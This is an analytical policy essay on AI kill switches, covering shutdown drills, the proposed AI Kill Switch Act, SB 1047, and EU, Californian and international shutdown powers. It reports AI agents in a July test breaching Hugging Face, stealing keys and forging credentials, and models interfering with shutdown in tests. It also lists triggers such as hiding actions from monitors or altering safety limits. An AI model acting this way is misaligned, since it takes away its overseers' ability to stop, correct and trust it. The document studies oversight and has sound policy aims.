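A kill switch fails most clearly with open-weight models, because a government could order websites to remove the weights but existing copies would still work. Woods (2026) argues in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* that a simple kill switch no longer exists, if it ever did, and wants national experts to meet regularly and share information quickly. Quick sharing would have been useful in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect their investigations until 20 July, a week after the last recovered action, when they found the same credentials in both.

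A system may also try to avoid being switched off. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though this doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. Putting the switch on equipment the model can't reach would help, but the July agents repeatedly reached equipment their developer thought was out of bounds.

### When the switch itself does damage

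False alarms become a serious problem when there are many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for its July tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 agents, staff would get 20 false alarms, and checking each for 30 minutes would take ten hours. An automatic switch that stopped only the flagged agents would spoil 20 runs, but one that withdrew the whole model after every alarm would be too disruptive. Automation therefore makes most sense for narrow measures, such as stopping one agent, with people deciding on wider ones, such as withdrawing a model.

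A justified shutdown can still harm people who depend on the model. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, all of their users lost access. An executive at the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Customers could prepare by listing the work that depends on each model and arranging a substitute. A hospital that has done this can accept a shutdown much more easily, which may make the model's developer less reluctant to order one.

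Restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety systems blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. If the authorities had shut down every capable model during the breach, Hugging Face would have lost that model too.

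Attackers could use the switch themselves. Someone who stole a licensing authority's secret key could keep forbidden chips running, and someone who took over its servers could shut down everyone else's chips. The July agents stole keys of this kind from OpenAI and Hugging Face and used them to forge credentials. An attacker might not need a key to trigger a dead-man's switch, since blocking the renewal signals would stop the system.

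The usual protection is to require several people to approve an action, which makes theft and mistakes less dangerous but takes longer. One compromise would let a single engineer stop an agent but require two or three people to withdraw a model and more people to stop a whole cluster. Restarting should always need more approval than stopping, because restarting a dangerous system too early could be far worse than a few hours' delay.

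### What a credible drill would test

Goryachev suggests asking who has the authority to stop an agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and when somebody last tested the whole process. An unannounced drill at such a time should measure how long it takes from the agent's first forbidden action until its last copy stops. Measuring only how fast staff answer an alert could miss most of the delay.

The testers could hide a harmless program, a duplicate of it on another cloud service, a spare password and an old saved version of a model, without telling the responders how many items to look for. Responders who stopped the main program would still fail if they missed the duplicate or left the password working.

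Other drills should remove something the responders rely on, such as the monitoring system or the engineer who normally makes the decision. Some alarms should be ambiguous, to test whether staff actually pause when they are unsure. The cloud company and a few customers should take part, so everyone learns whether the substitutes work and how long a safe restart takes.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a kill switch works. If a switch fails a fraction $f$ of the time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent drills is $(1-f)^n$. A switch that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing ten in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. Even those drills would cover only the kinds of failure the testers had thought to include, and drills on a harmless test program don't show whether the switch can stop a system that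 resists shutdown.

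## Who may order a shutdown

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. No American law required the company to be able to stop them, and no official had clear authority to order a shutdown. Governments and companies have been discussing such requirements and powers since 2024.

### A promise in Seoul and a veto in California

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Each company would judge its own models and nobody else could order a stop, although some newspapers called the agreement a kill switch. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies could also rewrite their thresholds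 later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

California's legislature went further that summer with a bill, SB 1047. Before training a model that used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost more than \$100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The shutdown would have covered the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face opposed it, and critics complained of "technically infeasible requirements" (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*).

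Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. The bill, H.R. 9917, would give shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

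The bill covers a company if it operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers that system to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop inference, end all access, suspend particular users and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Unlike SB 1047, the list doesn't mention stopping a training run. An order to "shut down" a technology might cover its training, but a company could dispute that in court.

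The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from the shutdown mechanism.
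- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after the system had misbehaved. The trigger about unintended goals is hard to apply to open-ended AI, because its designers don't specify the results in advance. The trigger might never apply if the designers say they intended whatever emerged, but it could apply every day if they intended only the goals they had written down.

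The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement. Any order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, preserve the weights and records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check compliance through audits or site visits. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no direct access to developers' servers.

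A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request would go to the same Secretary and would not suspend the order. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

Breaking the law would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine is nearly fifteen times the average daily revenue of a company that only just meets the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. But Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would have taken only 11% of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

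One clause could weaken the duty considerably. A violation doesn't count if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause might let a company whose switch failed during an emergency escape a penalty by repairing the switch within a month. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to defects that the company finds in a drill.

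By 19 October, the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

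The bill may have a better chance next year. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lieu will join the party's House leadership. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump could still veto the bill.

### A threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper

The bill's \$100 million test uses the price of cloud computing in the United States. At \$2 per chip-hour and the useful speed assumed in the earlier cost illustration, that buys

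$$\frac{10^{8}}{2}\times3600\times4\times10^{14}\approx7\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A fixed budget buys twice as much computing at \$1 per chip-hour as at \$2. A threshold set in dollars therefore corresponds to more FLOP as computing gets cheaper, while a threshold set in FLOP, such as the $10^{26}$ FLOP in California's SB 53, stays the same.

Chip performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year. If cloud prices per operation fall at the same rate, the threshold will rise to about $5.3\times10^{26}$ FLOP in five years, and a developer could then repeat the largest training run known today without reaching it.

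Better training methods weaken both kinds of threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in two years a model just under a fixed limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP would be as capable as one that takes $9\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train today. A model just under the dollar limit would match one that takes about $1.4\times10^{27}$ FLOP today, nearly three times the compute of the largest known training run.

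SB 1047 would eventually have had the same problem. A model had to exceed both its compute limit and its dollar limit to be covered, so the dollar limit would have determined which models were covered once a chip-hour cost less than about $1.44.

It also matters which computing counts. At the cloud prices of its day, GPT-4's final training run would have cost roughly $80 million, and all the computing used to develop it about $180 million. The bill's word "developed" suggests the larger figure, but CISA would have to decide that, as well as whether someone who adapts an open-weight model must count the original developer's computing.

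CISA could correct the drift, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that. But a later administration could use the same power to raise the threshold or exempt more companies.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not cover a company that uses a powerful system only for its own work, however much the system cost. This is a serious gap for open-ended AI, because a developer could run a search for better AI designs for months and sell only the finished results, and the Secretary would have no power under the bill to interrupt the search. The bill also exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

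Most state-run projects would not be covered, for similar reasons. An intelligence agency doesn't normally sell its AI as an online service or earn $500 million from it.

The bill may also not cover the breach that prompted it. Covered incidents exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, since under the bill red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case that the exclusion applies.

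The reporting deadline would also have been too late in July. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI had taken all 15, the government would have received the report on 4 August, six days after the company finished shutting down the models.

Open-weight models are an even harder case. CISA must consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it might try to apply the law to publishers. But a publisher can't stop inference on other people's copies. Requiring publishers to be able to do so would in effect forbid them from publishing the weights, which the bill doesn't openly propose.

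### Powers in Europe, California and Britain

The European Union already has a related power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion of revenue, that is up to $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the highest American rate.

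The Commission doesn't have to wait for deaths or a loss of control, but it can withdraw a model only from the European market, so the developer could keep running it elsewhere. The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. It therefore shares some gaps with the American bill and would be awkward to use against agents in the middle of an attack.

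After the summer's AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His office published the resulting proposals on 18 November in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which Random Lengths News reprinted as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In it, his office calls for the state to have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

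Under these proposals, the state could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal bill doesn't set a standard of evidence or require officials to lift an order.

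Under the proposals, the company would respond first, and California would step in if the company refused or failed to act. Developers would have to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training and disable agents. Independent testers would regularly check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Stopping models already on independent servers would still be difficult, according to the report behind the proposals.

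Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more AI, and companies would have to disclose how much computing power they used for it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would bring some open-ended projects under supervision before they produced anything for sale.

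None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom wanted the legislature to act within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He had less than six weeks left in office and needed legislative leaders to agree before calling a special session (Focal News, 2026, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the plan may not depend on Newsom acting before he leaves.

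Congress might restrict what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum.

A proposal in the British Parliament concerns shutting down data centres instead of withdrawing models. A shutdown could stop an unreleased model or a training run, and officials wouldn't have to decide which company's software was responsible. But it could stop only machines in Britain, and closing a shared site would interrupt every other customer there.

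### When export controls became a kill switch

The American government has already caused a shutdown without these new powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to the sponsors' statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

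The shutdown happened quickly because the models ran as a service that one company controlled. It went further than the order required, since Americans could lawfully have kept their access. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, much of the service would have kept running under the same order. The order also would not have stopped a dangerous agent working inside the company for American staff.

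Export controls have fewer safeguards than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department doesn't need to find that an incident has happened before imposing them, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. The government can therefore already interfere with an AI company, at least if the company has foreign customers. The new bill would require more justification, but officials could still use export controls instead.

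### The case against a government switch

**Abuse of power** is the most serious objection. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. After a real incident, an unscrupulous Secretary might add a newspaper's or an opponent's account to the order. The threat of a shutdown could also make a company more cooperative on unrelated matters. Outsiders might struggle to notice such abuse, because the bill exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws.

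The bill's safeguards are a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and court review. These would probably deter an obviously political order, but a doubtful one could do a lot of damage before a court ruled, since customers might leave after a week without service. If an order lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it, officials would have time to deal with an emergency without being able to keep a company closed indefinitely.

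Newsom himself raised the objection of **false security** in 2024. A switch at a few large companies can't stop open-weight models, foreign projects or a system whose misbehavior nobody has noticed. Officials with a switch might also feel less need to prevent dangerous development.

Lieu answers that the advanced closed models are already causing trouble. He told CNBC in August that they were carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). That is a good reason to start with them, as their developers can still turn them off. But the law would have to cover internal tests and unreleased models to deal with the incidents he cites.

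Companies may also report fewer incidents. If telling CISA about strange behaviour could lead to a shutdown, a manager has a reason to call the behaviour a software fault. Drafters could reduce this temptation by punishing late reports more heavily than early ones and by protecting employees who report incidents themselves. California's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

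Businesses that have built their work around one model worry that a shutdown could damage the services that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem. The bill tells CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but it doesn't require customers to have a backup. Officials might therefore hesitate to stop a dangerous model that a power company relied on.

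Supporters also dispute that a shutdown duty would slow the industry. One argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible when the customer is, for example, a bank choosing between two AI suppliers. But the incentive to build a shutdown switch is much weaker for models that developers use only internally, so a legal duty would make the most difference there.

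### An international off-switch

A national switch can't stop a dangerous project in another country. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a symmetric off-switch, which would give rival powers the same ability to stop frontier AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports Lieu's bill, wants an international ban on superintelligence. Governments would need some way to stop a project that broke it.

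A symmetric switch could be a dead-man's switch with two controllers. Every frontier cluster would need regular permission from both the US and China to keep running, and either country could stop all of them by withholding permission. Because this would also stop the country's own systems, it should discourage frivolous use.

Even if the US and China had equal power to order a shutdown, it would affect them unequally. The US had about five times as much AI supercomputing power as China in 2025, so a general shutdown would leave far more American capacity idle. Whichever country was behind could use the switch to stop the other from extending its lead. If Beijing ordered a shutdown, Washington would probably suspect this motive even if Beijing had found a real danger.

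The alternative, letting each country stop only the other's systems, would be far more dangerous, because whichever country acted first could disable its rival and keep its own AI running. Neither country would accept that risk for its military systems. But if they exempted military systems, either could move a forbidden project to an army base.

Requiring several keys would make mistakes and abuse less likely, though it would also make a justified stop harder to order. Suppose each keyholder has an 80% chance of supporting a justified stop and a 5% chance of supporting an unjustified one, independently of the others. The last column gives the chance of a justified stop when the country responsible for the dangerous project refuses to use its key:

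| Keys needed | Justified stop | Unjustified stop | Justified stop if the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 10% | 80% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.7% | 64% |

Requiring both keys prevents nearly all unjustified shutdowns, but it lets each country veto the shutdown of its own project. A third keyholder solves much of this problem if both countries trust it. Neither would accept an ally of the other, and a neutral body would need enough technical staff to judge an emergency within hours. The percentages also hold only if the keyholders decide independently, and false intelligence could mislead all three at once.

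Any remote switch would also depend on chip-licensing technology that isn't ready, and one that could stop every frontier cluster worldwide would be a very attractive target for hackers. Governments could avoid much of this risk by each controlling their own switches. Each would promise to stop a named system when another government presented evidence against it, then let inspectors confirm that it was off. This would be slower and would depend on the accused government's cooperation, but no government would have to give a rival remote access to its machines.

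No international off-switch is known to exist in either form. The incident channel that the US announced in September 2026 could let the US and Chinese governments warn each other about a dangerous system, but it doesn't oblige either to shut one down.
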